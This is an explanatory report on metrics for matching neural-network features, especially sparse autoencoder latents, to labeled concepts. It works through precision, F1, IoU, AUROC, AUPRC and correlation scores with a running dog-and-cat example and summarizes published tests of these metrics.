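# Scoring how well model features match labeled concepts: clustering, matching and detection metrics

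## What is being compared: features, concepts and a table of counts

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A common procedure splits the network's internal activity into many separate signals, called features, and then checks whether they match concepts people have names for, such as dogs, Arabic script or words that begin with S. The formulas for scoring the match come mostly from two older fields, the evaluation of clustering algorithms and the evaluation of detectors. These formulas can rank features differently, so two researchers with the same features and labels can choose different features as "the dog feature" if one uses precision and the other uses F1.

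### Features and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A feature is anything that reduces these activations to one number per input. It can be a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations (a weighted sum of neurons), or one output of a sparse autoencoder. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any function that takes an input and returns a single number as a feature. Papers also call features "units" or "latents".

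Neurons are the obvious units to compare with concepts, but often poor ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The paper's preferred explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If that is right, the units worth labeling are directions in activation space, which outnumber the neurons and have to be found before they can be labeled.

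A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes an activation vector x from the model and computes a longer vector z, then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of z is zero or positive. Training adjusts W, V, b and c. In the basic design, it minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of z). The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes positive entries of z, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation vector from a handful of nonzero entries. Each entry of z is one feature, and the corresponding column of V is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Other designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z.

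Training uses no labels for concepts such as dogs or Arabic, so the features come out with index numbers rather than names. There are also many of them. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into 131,072 in their largest. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven language models whose activation vectors have between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. It provides a separate autoencoder for each layer, with dictionaries of 32K to 128K features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

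Researchers choose between autoencoder designs partly by how well their features match known concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes progress as a series of small benchmark comparisons, with later work building on whichever variant won. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders. The "Matryoshka" design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best at detecting concepts but trailed some rivals at reconstruction. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, uses Matryoshka training, partly because the company says it helps detect more useful concepts. Researchers also use scores of the same kind to rank text explanations of single neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues found that earlier studies used many different metrics, often without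 justifying the choice.

### Concept labels

For scoring, a concept is a property with a yes-or-no label on each input. An input may be a whole image, a passage of text or a single token (a word or part of one), as long as the feature's value and the label refer to the same input.

Concept labels come from many sources. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes of color, shape and pattern, and everyday scenes labeled with the objects present. Some concepts can be labeled by a rule. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, labeled tokens by their first letter, and Bricken and colleagues recognized Arabic script by its range of character codes. Other studies ask crowd workers, use another model's guesses, or generate images from a prompt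 and treat the prompt as the label. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that when the generated images serve as positives and an ordinary dataset as negatives, some of the negatives also contain the concept.

Synthetic data avoids labeling errors. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes artificial activation vectors by adding up known directions, each with its own on-off pattern. The standard setup has 16,384 directions. The true directions and labels are therefore exact, but it is unknown how closely the artificial data resembles a real model's activations.

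### Four counts

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs. Of these, 100 carry the label "dog", 50 carry the label "cat", and 850 carry neither; none carries both. An autoencoder has four features of interest:

- A fires on 60 of the dogs and on nothing else.
- B fires on the other 40 dogs and on nothing else.
- C fires on all 50 cats and on 50 inputs with neither label.
- D fires on all the dogs and all the cats.

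"Fires" here means that the feature's value is above zero, which is the rule in *Qwen-Scope* and in much other work, though other thresholds are possible and change the counts. Once firing is a yes-or-no matter, a feature and a concept sort every input into one of four cells. For feature A and the concept "dog":

| | Dog | Not dog |
|---|---|---|
| **A fires** | 60 (both) | 0 (feature only) |
| **A does not fire** | 40 (concept only) | 900 (neither) |

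In the language of detection these are true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Four common scores follow from them.

- Precision = both / (both + feature only). This is the share of inputs on which the feature fires that carry the concept. For A and dog it is 60/60 = 1.
- Recall = both / (both + concept only), the share of inputs carrying the concept on which the feature fires: 60/100 = 0.6.
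- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2 × both / (2 × both + feature only + concept only). Here it is 120/160 = 0.75. A harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two ingredients, so a feature cannot buy a high F1 with precision alone.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = both / (both + feature only + concept only), or 60/100 = 0.6.

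Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU rank feature-concept pairs in the same order. None of the four scores uses the "neither" cell, which holds nearly all the data when the concept is rare and the feature is rarely active.

These definitions and the rest of this report treat the feature as the detector and the label as the truth. The literature is split on this convention. Oikarinen and colleagues instead treat the label as a prediction of when the feature will fire, which swaps "feature only" with "concept only" and precision with recall. In their example, a "pets" neuron fires on two dogs and a cat out of six animal pictures. For the concept "animal", they report a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, whereas treating the feature as the detector gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. IoU (0.5 here) and F1 are the same under both conventions.

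Bricken and colleagues use another pair of terms. By specificity they mean that the concept is usually present when the feature is on, which is precision, and by sensitivity they mean that the feature is usually on when the concept is present. (In medical statistics, specificity is instead the share of negatives that a test correctly identifies as negative, which is usually a much higher number.) The Arabic-script feature they examined is a strong match. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired.

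The table below gives the scores for the running example. It leaves out three pairs: A with cat, B with cat, and C with dog. The two members of each pair share no inputs, so these pairs score zero on every metric.

| Pair | Both | Feature only | Concept only | Neither | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–dog | 60 | 0 | 40 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B–dog | 40 | 0 | 60 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
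| D–dog | 100 | 50 | 0 | 850 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| C–cat | 50 | 50 | 0 | 900 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| D–cat | 50 | 100 | 0 | 850 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The best match for the dog concept depends on the metric. A and B tie for the highest precision, but D has the highest recall, F1 and IoU, although it looks much more like a feature for pets and a third of the inputs it fires on are not labeled as dogs. The best match for cats is clearer, since C has higher precision than D and the same recall. But C's precision of 0.50 depends on the labels being right. If the 50 extra inputs turned out to show cats that the annotators had missed, C would be a perfect cat detector.

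### Splitting and absorption

A and B are an example of feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several narrower features. This is common in autoencoders and tends to increase with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw it with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one base64 feature, while the one with 4,096 had three, which fired mainly on letters, on digits, and on strings that encoded ASCII text. With 16,384 features there were many more. Chanin and colleagues found a simpler case, in which "starts with L" had split into one feature for lowercase l and another for capital L. They don't consider this a defect in itself, since both halves are easy to recognize and a user may even prefer them, but it lowers the score of each half. A and B have perfect precision and together cover every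 dog, but neither has as high an F1 score as D.

Some concepts spread over several features in a different way. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which might correspond to one feature for stripes and another for bellies. An input has the concept only when both features fire, whereas with A and B either one is enough. Each feature on its own also fires on inputs without the concept, which lowers its precision.

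Feature absorption is less benign. A general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should detect because a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B that looked like a good detector of tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature specific to that word fired instead, and it carried a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

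Chanin and colleagues traced the cause of absorption with a toy model of four true features. When the four fired independently, the autoencoder recovered each of them. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, appeared only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The autoencoder's unit for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, which lowered its recall to 0.8, and the unit for feature 1 took on the sum of the two directions. This reconstructs the input as well as before with one active unit instead of two, and the training objective rewards using fewer active units. Real concepts often imply one another in the same way, as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal", and the researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

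The four counts don't distinguish absorption from splitting. A general dog feature that fails to fire on 40 golden retrievers because a golden-retriever feature fires instead would have the same table as A. To find out which has happened, one has to check what the 40 inputs in the "concept only" cell have in common and what else fires on them.

### Sets, partitions and lists

So far each feature and each concept has been a set of inputs, and the scores have measured how much two sets overlap. This detection view puts no restriction on the sets, so an input can belong to several concepts and activate several features. Klotz and colleagues use this view when they look for the feature with the highest F1 for each bird attribute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead start with each learned feature, match it to the true direction it most resembles, and compute precision, recall and F1 for the feature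 as a detector of that direction.

Clustering metrics such as purity, the adjusted Rand index and normalized mutual information compare two partitions, which are divisions of the inputs into groups so that each input belongs to exactly one group. In the example, the labels form a partition into 100 dogs, 50 cats and 850 others, but the features do not, because every dog activates two of them (D and either A or B) and 800 inputs activate none. A real autoencoder with 50 or 100 active features per token is even further from a partition. Labels also fail to form a partition when one concept implies another, as golden retriever implies dog. Computing a clustering score therefore requires first putting each input in a single group, for instance by assigning it to its most strongly active feature.

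One can also look for the best way to pair features with concepts. This assignment view needs a similarity for every possible pair, but the similarity need not come from counting inputs. For synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the angle between learned and true directions, and allow each direction at most one partner. With the F1 scores in the example, the same rule pairs D with dog and C with cat. It leaves A and B without partners, even though between them they fire on exactly the 100 dogs.

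## Choosing a score for one feature and one concept

For the concept "dog", feature A has higher precision than feature D but a lower F1. A misses 40 dogs, while D fires on 50 cats. Scores for a feature and a concept differ mainly in how much each of these two types of error lowers them. When the concept is rare, some scores barely drop in response to one of the two types.

### Weighting precision against recall

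F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. F-beta is a more general version with an adjustable weight β:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Values of β above 1 put more weight on recall, and values below 1 put more on precision. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.88 for dog and D scores 0.71. With β = 2, A scores 0.65 and D scores 0.91. The two features tie at β ≈ 0.87, so D's lead under F1 depends on the weight, which few people choose deliberately. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) found that F1 was among the most common scores in its collection of benchmark results, while F-beta with any other weight appeared only once.

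Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, considers F1 unsuitable for most of its uses. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F\**, describe a narrower complaint. Precision is a probability given that the detector fired, while recall is a probability given that the concept is present, so an average of the two is not the probability of anything. Hand and colleagues propose reporting F1/(2 − F1) instead, which equals IoU and is easy to interpret. Of the inputs where the detector fired or the concept is present, it is the share where both are true.

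### Counting the inputs with neither

F1 and IoU ignore the "neither" cell. Accuracy includes it:

accuracy = (both + neither) / all inputs

A's accuracy for dog is 0.96, only 0.06 higher than that of a feature that never fires, which is right about all 900 inputs without dogs. For cat, a feature that never fires scores 0.95. This is the same as C, which fires on every cat, and higher than D, which also fires on every cat but scores 0.90.

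Balanced accuracy is meant to fix this by giving inputs with and without the concept equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [recall + neither / (neither + feature only)]

A feature that never fires now scores 0.5, and so does one that always fires. But the second term divides the false positives by the number of inputs without the concept, which is huge when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept occurs in 1,000 of a million inputs, and a feature fires on all of these and on 9,000 others. Only a tenth of the inputs on which it fires carry the concept, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.995. Its F1 is 0.18. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) makes the same criticism, that balanced accuracy fails to detect low precision, and recommends the Matthews correlation instead:

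Matthews = (both × neither − feature only × concept only) / √[(both + feature only)(both + concept only)(neither + feature only)(neither + concept only)]

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a feature unrelated to the concept. In the million-input example it is 0.31.

In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) prefer MCC because it is high only when the detector does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. The difference matters most for common concepts. If 90% of inputs carry a concept, a feature that fires on every input has an F1 of 0.95, although it carries no information about the concept. Its MCC is 0/0, which software usually reports as 0.

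F1 and the Matthews correlation are closer for rare concepts. When "neither" is much larger than the other cells, the Matthews correlation is approximately √(precision × recall), the geometric mean of precision and recall, while F1 is their harmonic mean. The geometric mean falls less when one of them is low, so the two scores can still rank features differently. For example, suppose B fires on 40 dogs and nothing else, and another feature fires on 60 dogs and 40 other inputs. The other feature has the higher F1 (0.60 against 0.57), but B has the higher Matthews correlation (0.61 against 0.56).

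*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann, 2024) shows that as positives become very rare, the classifier that maximizes F1, IoU or the Matthews correlation finds only a very small share of them, and in some cases that share tends to zero. Even a small false-positive rate then produces more false positives than there are positives, so the best-scoring classifier hardly ever fires. A feature threshold chosen to maximize F1 on a very rare concept may therefore detect only the concept's clearest instances.

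### Using how strongly a feature fires

All these scores depend only on whether a feature fires. Others also use how strongly it fires, so they can distinguish a feature that fires strongly on dogs and weakly on cats from one that does the reverse.

**Areas under curves.** The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (how often the feature fires on inputs without the concept) as the firing threshold falls. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that the feature has a higher value on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it, with ties counting half. AUROC depends only on the order of the feature's values, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged, as *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes.

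The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. To compute the area under it, AUPRC, one lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that step, and adds the products. This method is also called average precision.

If D fires more strongly on every cat than on any dog, its AUROC for dog is still 0.94, because each dog outranks the 850 inputs with neither label, but its AUPRC is 0.45. If D instead fires more strongly on every dog than on any cat, both areas are 1, and a higher threshold would make D a perfect dog detector. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, gives a more extreme example with a rare class, where AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32.

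Examples like these have led many researchers to conclude that AUPRC is the better score whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They show that

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / firing rate(t)]

Here t ranges over the feature's values on inputs that carry the concept, FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t, and firing rate(t) is the share of all inputs with values above t. Apart from the fixed factor for prevalence, the formulas differ only in that AUPRC divides by the firing rate, which is smallest at high thresholds. AUPRC therefore penalizes false positives most when they are among the feature's strongest activations, while AUROC weights errors equally at every level. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should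 depend on which errors matter to the user, regardless of prevalence. By that argument, AUPRC suits a researcher who interprets a feature from its top activations, and AUROC suits one who cares equally about weak activations.

AUPRC has two practical drawbacks. First, it changes with prevalence even when the feature's behavior on inputs with the concept and on inputs without it stays the same. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, held the true-positive and true-negative rates fixed and cut the share of positives from 50% to 5%. AUROC stayed the same, while AUPRC fell by at least 0.2 for most combinations of the two rates. A shift in prevalence can also change how AUPRC ranks classifiers (*Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification*, 2023). Second, when there are few positives, the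 measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one (*Resolving power*, 2023).

Studies of sparse autoencoders use both kinds of score. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports average precision for image patches over 151 scene classes. To find features that match the diagnostic traits of butterflies, it uses a score based on the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which counts the same pairs of inputs as AUROC does.

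**Correlations and averages.** Write a for the feature's value and c for the label, with c = 1 if the input carries the concept and 0 otherwise. The Pearson correlation is

r = mean of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

where ā and c̄ are the means. When a is also just 0 or 1, this formula gives the Matthews correlation, as *Sctensor detects many-to-many cell–cell interactions from single cell RNA-sequencing data* notes. Adding a constant to the feature or multiplying it by a positive number changes nothing. Uneven firing does lower the score, however. Take a feature that fires on exactly the 100 dogs, with a value of 10 on ten of them and 1 on the rest. It separates dogs from everything else perfectly, so both areas are 1, but its Pearson correlation with "dog" is only 0.56.

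Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. For features that are zero on most inputs, the means are small and the two scores are close. With yes-or-no firing, for example, A and dog have a cosine of 0.77 and a Pearson correlation of 0.76. Mean activation difference is the feature's average value on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. Doubling a feature doubles this score, so comparing features requires rescaling them first.

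The table shows the running example with firing treated as yes or no. In that case, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, the Pearson correlation equals the Matthews correlation coefficient, and the mean activation difference equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1.

| Pair | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy, AUROC | AUPRC | Matthews, Pearson | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–dog | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
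| B–dog | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| D–dog | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| C–cat | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| D–cat | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Never fires–dog | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | undefined | undefined |

A scores higher than D for dog only in the accuracy column. C and D have nearly the same balanced accuracy for cat, although half of C's firing is on cats and only a third of D's is.

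### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues collected the scores used by 19 earlier methods for evaluating neuron explanations, added standard ones that nobody had tried, and tested 18 scores in all. They reason that a concept that describes a feature correctly should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad.

1. Take a feature and its correct concept, and compute the score.
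2. For the missing-labels test, remove each positive label with probability one half. This imitates a concept that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a feature that fires on all cats.
3. For the extra-labels test, add positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until the expected number has doubled. This imitates a concept that is too broad, such as "animal" for a feature that fires only on dogs.
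4. Compute the score again. The feature counts as a success if the score has dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale where the score's possible values run from 0 to 1.
5. Report the percentage of features that succeed.

The researchers ran both tests in eight settings, which covered final-layer and hidden-layer neurons of image classifiers, detectors for bird attributes, and the outputs of two GPT-2 language models for the 500 most common tokens. The researchers also simulated ideal neurons that fire exactly when the concept is present, at frequencies from about one input in two to one in 10,000. To pass, a score had to succeed more than 90% of the time on average in both tests, for real and for simulated neurons.

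Oikarinen and colleagues swap the meanings that "precision" and "recall" have in this report, because they want to know whether an explanation lets someone predict the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) use the terms the same way as Oikarinen and colleagues in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Others use them the opposite way, so the evaluation in which people check whether a neuron's top inputs show the concept appears in the literature as both precision and recall.

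Balanced accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC also depend on whether the feature is used to detect the concept or the reverse. In the appendix of Oikarinen and colleagues' paper, "AUC" and "AUPRC" are computed by ranking inputs by the concept label and checking whether the neuron fires. The "inverse" versions are computed by ranking inputs by the neuron's activation and checking the label, which is what most people mean by the AUROC or AUPRC of a detector. The table below lists each score first by its name when the feature is the detector. The last column is from a second test, on neurons whose function is known.

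| Score, feature as detector | Name in the paper | Missing labels (%) | Extra labels (%) | Result | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | pass | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.5 | 99.3 | pass | 0.867 |
| AUPRC with the feature as truth | AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | pass | 0.841 |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7 | 99.8 | pass | 0.814 |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | pass | 0.814 |
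| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 99.5 | fail | 0.809 |
| Recall | Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | fail | 0.804 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | WPMI | 95.9 | 58.8 | borderline | 0.800 |
| Balanced accuracy with the feature as truth | Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | fail | 0.798 |
| AUROC with the feature as truth | AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | fail | 0.765 |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | fail | 0.757 |
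| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | fail | 0.722 |
| Mean activation difference | MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 | fail | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 95.6 | borderline | 0.690 |
| Precision | Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | fail | 0.672 |
| Pearson, top-and-random sampling | Correlation (T&R) | 87.8 | 60.3 | fail | 0.661 |
| Spearman, top-and-random sampling | Spearman (T&R) | 80.0 | 59.8 | fail | 0.342 |
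| Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | fail | 0.085 |

Top-and-random sampling computes the score on a mix of random inputs and the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Weighted pointwise mutual information sums the log of the concept label over the inputs where the feature fires, and corrects for how common the concept is. Whether it passes depends on how that correction is set.

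AUPRC with the feature as detector is borderline because it fails only when the concept covers about half of all inputs, a case that matters little for sparse features. Doubling such a concept's coverage makes it present in nearly all inputs, and any feature then has an AUPRC of almost 1.

### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

An ideal dog feature fires on exactly the 100 dogs and starts with a perfect score on every metric. Removing half of the dog labels leaves 50 inputs with both the label and the feature, 50 with only the feature and 900 with neither, the same counts as for C and cat. Precision drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, while recall stays at 1. Accuracy drops only to 0.95 and balanced accuracy to 0.97. If we instead add the dog label to 100 random unlabeled inputs, precision stays at 1, while recall drops to 0.5, F1 to 0.67, accuracy to 0.90 and balanced accuracy to 0.75.

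Oikarinen and colleagues worked out how these drops depend on prevalence, p. F1 always falls by 1/3 and IoU by 1/2. Accuracy falls by p/2 in the missing-labels test and by p in the extra-labels test. Balanced accuracy falls by 1/4 in the extra-labels test but only by p/(2(2 − p)) in the missing-labels test, which is 0.00025 for a concept present in one input in 1,000.

So when the feature is the detector and the concept is rare, balanced accuracy, AUROC and mean activation difference hardly distinguish a feature that fires only on the concept from one that also fires on many other inputs. Spearman correlation and accuracy fail both tests because the many inputs with neither the feature nor the concept largely determine the score. Precision and recall fail however common the concept is, because precision does not count the concept inputs that the feature misses and recall does not count the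 other inputs that it fires on.

The results for real neurons fit this account. In the two bird settings, where the researchers kept only concepts present in at least 5% of images, AUROC passed the missing-labels test for every detector. In the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each class covers 0.1% of images, it passed for 21% of detectors. Sparse autoencoders are probably closer to the second case. With 100 active features out of 32,000, the average feature fires on about 0.3% of tokens, and the rate is lower in larger dictionaries.

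AUROC falls when labels go missing, but it often fails the test because the drop is smaller than the cutoff of 0.001. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to 0.0001, AUROC's success rate in the ImageNet setting rose from 21% to 78%. They respond that, for any cutoff, a score like AUROC will fail on a sufficiently rare concept, whereas F1 drops by the same amount at every prevalence. In practice, a drop of 0.0002 is also hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

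### Neurons whose function is known

The second test measures whether a score can pick out the right concept from many wrong ones. It uses neurons whose function is known, such as an image classifier's output neuron for "goldfish". The network's designers assigned that neuron to "goldfish", so "goldfish" is its correct explanation and every other class is incorrect. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of neurons and concepts in ten settings, more than a million pairs in total. They then sorted the pairs by score and also used AUPRC to measure how highly the correct pairs ranked. A perfect result is 1, and random guessing gives nearly 0. For scores with adjustable settings, such as the threshold for firing, they used the setting that worked best on a separate 5% of the neurons.

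Pearson correlation had the highest average, 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867. AUPRC averaged 0.841 with the feature treated as truth, but 0.690 when computed the usual way, by ranking inputs by activation. F1 and IoU both averaged 0.814, and Spearman correlation was last at 0.085. The researchers think scores based on the actual activation values did better than F1 because reducing activations to yes or no discards information, and no single threshold suits every neuron.

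Passing the first two tests only roughly predicts success on this one. Balanced accuracy fails the missing-labels test but scores within 0.005 of F1 here, while ordinary AUPRC, which nearly passes, scores below AUROC. AUPRC scores above 0.66 in seven settings and below 0.4 in the other three, which are the two sets of bird attributes and ImageNet with broad classes added to the narrow ones. Precision falls sharply in the same three settings. On ImageNet, it drops from 0.999 with only the narrow classes to 0.083 when the broad ones are added.

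This is probably because these settings mix common and rare concepts. A feature unrelated to a concept has a precision about equal to the concept's prevalence, so common concepts start with higher scores. Nested concepts are also a problem, because a neuron that fires only on golden retrievers has perfect precision for both "dog" and "animal". Pearson correlation, which subtracts the means, reached 0.94 in the same ImageNet setting. The weakness matters less when comparing many features for one fixed concept, because prevalence is then the same for all of them.

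### Limits of the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues present their first two tests as necessary conditions, so a score that fails should not be used alone, and one that passes may still be poor. Cosine similarity, for example, depends on a feature's average value, but a constant shift in that value may be meaningless because the next layer can absorb it. If A has the value 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its cosine is 0.77 with "dog" and 0.25 with "not a cat". After adding 1 to every value, the cosine is 0.47 with "dog" and 0.95 with "not a cat". When the researchers added 1 to the activations of a set of bird-attribute neurons, cosine's result in the second test dropped from about 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for all other scores stayed the same. They recommend Pearson correlation instead. The risk is smaller for sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs, than for ordinary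 neurons.

Another objection is that the tests use random labels, while real concepts that are too broad are broad in a systematic way. "Dog" includes "golden retriever", for example, and a retriever neuron may respond weakly to other dogs. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical. The same scores do clear the 90% mark, but some success rates changed considerably. For balanced accuracy with the feature as truth, success in the extra-labels test rose from 0% with random supersets to 65% with real ones. In the missing-labels test, F1's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

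Some settings also had weaker results than the averages suggest. F1 passed the missing-labels test for only 57% of the final-layer neurons in a classifier of places. For hidden neurons, whose correct concepts are unknown, the researchers used the concept with the highest IoU, which may have favored IoU and F1 in those two settings. Neither test used sparse autoencoder features. The researchers also warn against relying too heavily on the second test, because final-layer neurons may differ from the hidden units that people want to explain.

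Failing the missing-labels test can be useful when labels are incomplete. If annotators overlooked half of the dogs at random, a perfect dog feature would keep the same recall on average, but its precision and F1 would drop. Labels from image-generation prompts are incomplete in this way, and Oikarinen and colleagues accept that it makes sense to use scores that ignore missing labels there. They suggest combining such a score with one that passes the missing-labels test, as F1 combines recall with precision. For example, the harmonic mean of the two versions of balanced accuracy passed for simulated neurons at every prevalence, and slightly outperformed F1 in the two settings of the second test where they tried it.

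Precision also costs less to measure than Pearson correlation, because it needs labels only for the inputs on which a feature fires rather than for every input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a follow-up with human raters, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that a full measurement would cost about $600 for one neuron and one explanation. They cut this cost roughly 150-fold by showing raters the most informative inputs, correcting for that selection, and combining the ratings with Bayes' rule. Raters were wrong 13% of the time, which badly distorts scores for rare concepts if each input has only one rating. For a concept present in one input in 1,000, false positives would outnumber true positives by about 150 to 1 in the labels, and a perfect feature would have a Pearson correlation of 0.07.

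### Averages of F1 and IoU

Because IoU = F1/(2 − F1), the two scores rank individual feature-concept pairs in the same order. In medical image analysis, F1 is called Dice and IoU is called Jaccard. In the *SMILE-UHURA Challenge* (2024), a contest to trace small blood vessels in brain scans, both scores ranked the methods in the same order for each patient.

This agreement does not hold for averages. Suppose one autoencoder has F1 scores of 1.0 and 0.2 on two concepts, and another has 0.65 on both.

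| | F1 scores | Mean F1 | IoU scores | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autoencoder | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00, 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Second autoencoder | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.48 |

The second autoencoder has the higher mean F1, but the first has the higher mean IoU. The two scores are equal at 0 and 1, and IoU is lower everywhere in between. The gap is largest when F1 is about 0.59, where it reaches 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. *Understanding the Impact of Evaluation Metrics in Kinetic Models for Consensus-based Segmentation* (2024) gives the same bound. Switching from F1 to IoU therefore lowers the mean more for a system with uniformly middling scores than for one with a mix of very good and very bad matches.

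Benchmarks usually report averages. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, report the mean precision, recall and F1 over all features of an autoencoder. Mean IoU can't be calculated from mean F1. Applying the formula for converting F1 to IoU to the first autoencoder's mean F1 of 0.60 gives 0.43, but its mean IoU is 0.56. Mean F1 can't be calculated from mean precision and mean recall either. If one feature has precision 1 and recall 0.1 and another has the reverse, their mean precision and mean recall are both 0.55, but each feature has an F1 of only 0.18.

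## Deciding when a feature fires and which inputs to count

Feature D's F1 of 0.80 for "dog" depends on counting any value above zero as firing. If D's value is about 3 on dogs and about 1 on cats, a cutoff of 2 raises its F1 to 1, while a cutoff that keeps only its five strongest activations lowers its F1 to 0.10. The choice of inputs, the unit of counting and gaps in the labels can change any metric's score this much.

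### Zero, a percentile or a fitted cutoff

The simplest cutoff is zero, which Klotz and colleagues use for bird attributes. This discards information about activation strength, but they defend the loss because they consider a feature poorly disentangled if its weak and strong activations mean different things, and they think such a feature should score lower. By that standard, D's score of 0.80 is appropriate.

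Zero works less well for ordinary neurons, which may be positive on a large share of inputs and whose scales differ. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, instead gave each unit of an image classifier its own cutoff, based on a percentile. They worked with pixels, using a dataset in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each location in its grid.
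2. Find the value T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the value is at least T.
4. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels labeled with a concept, adding up pixels over the whole dataset.
5. Call the unit a detector for the concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, keep the best.

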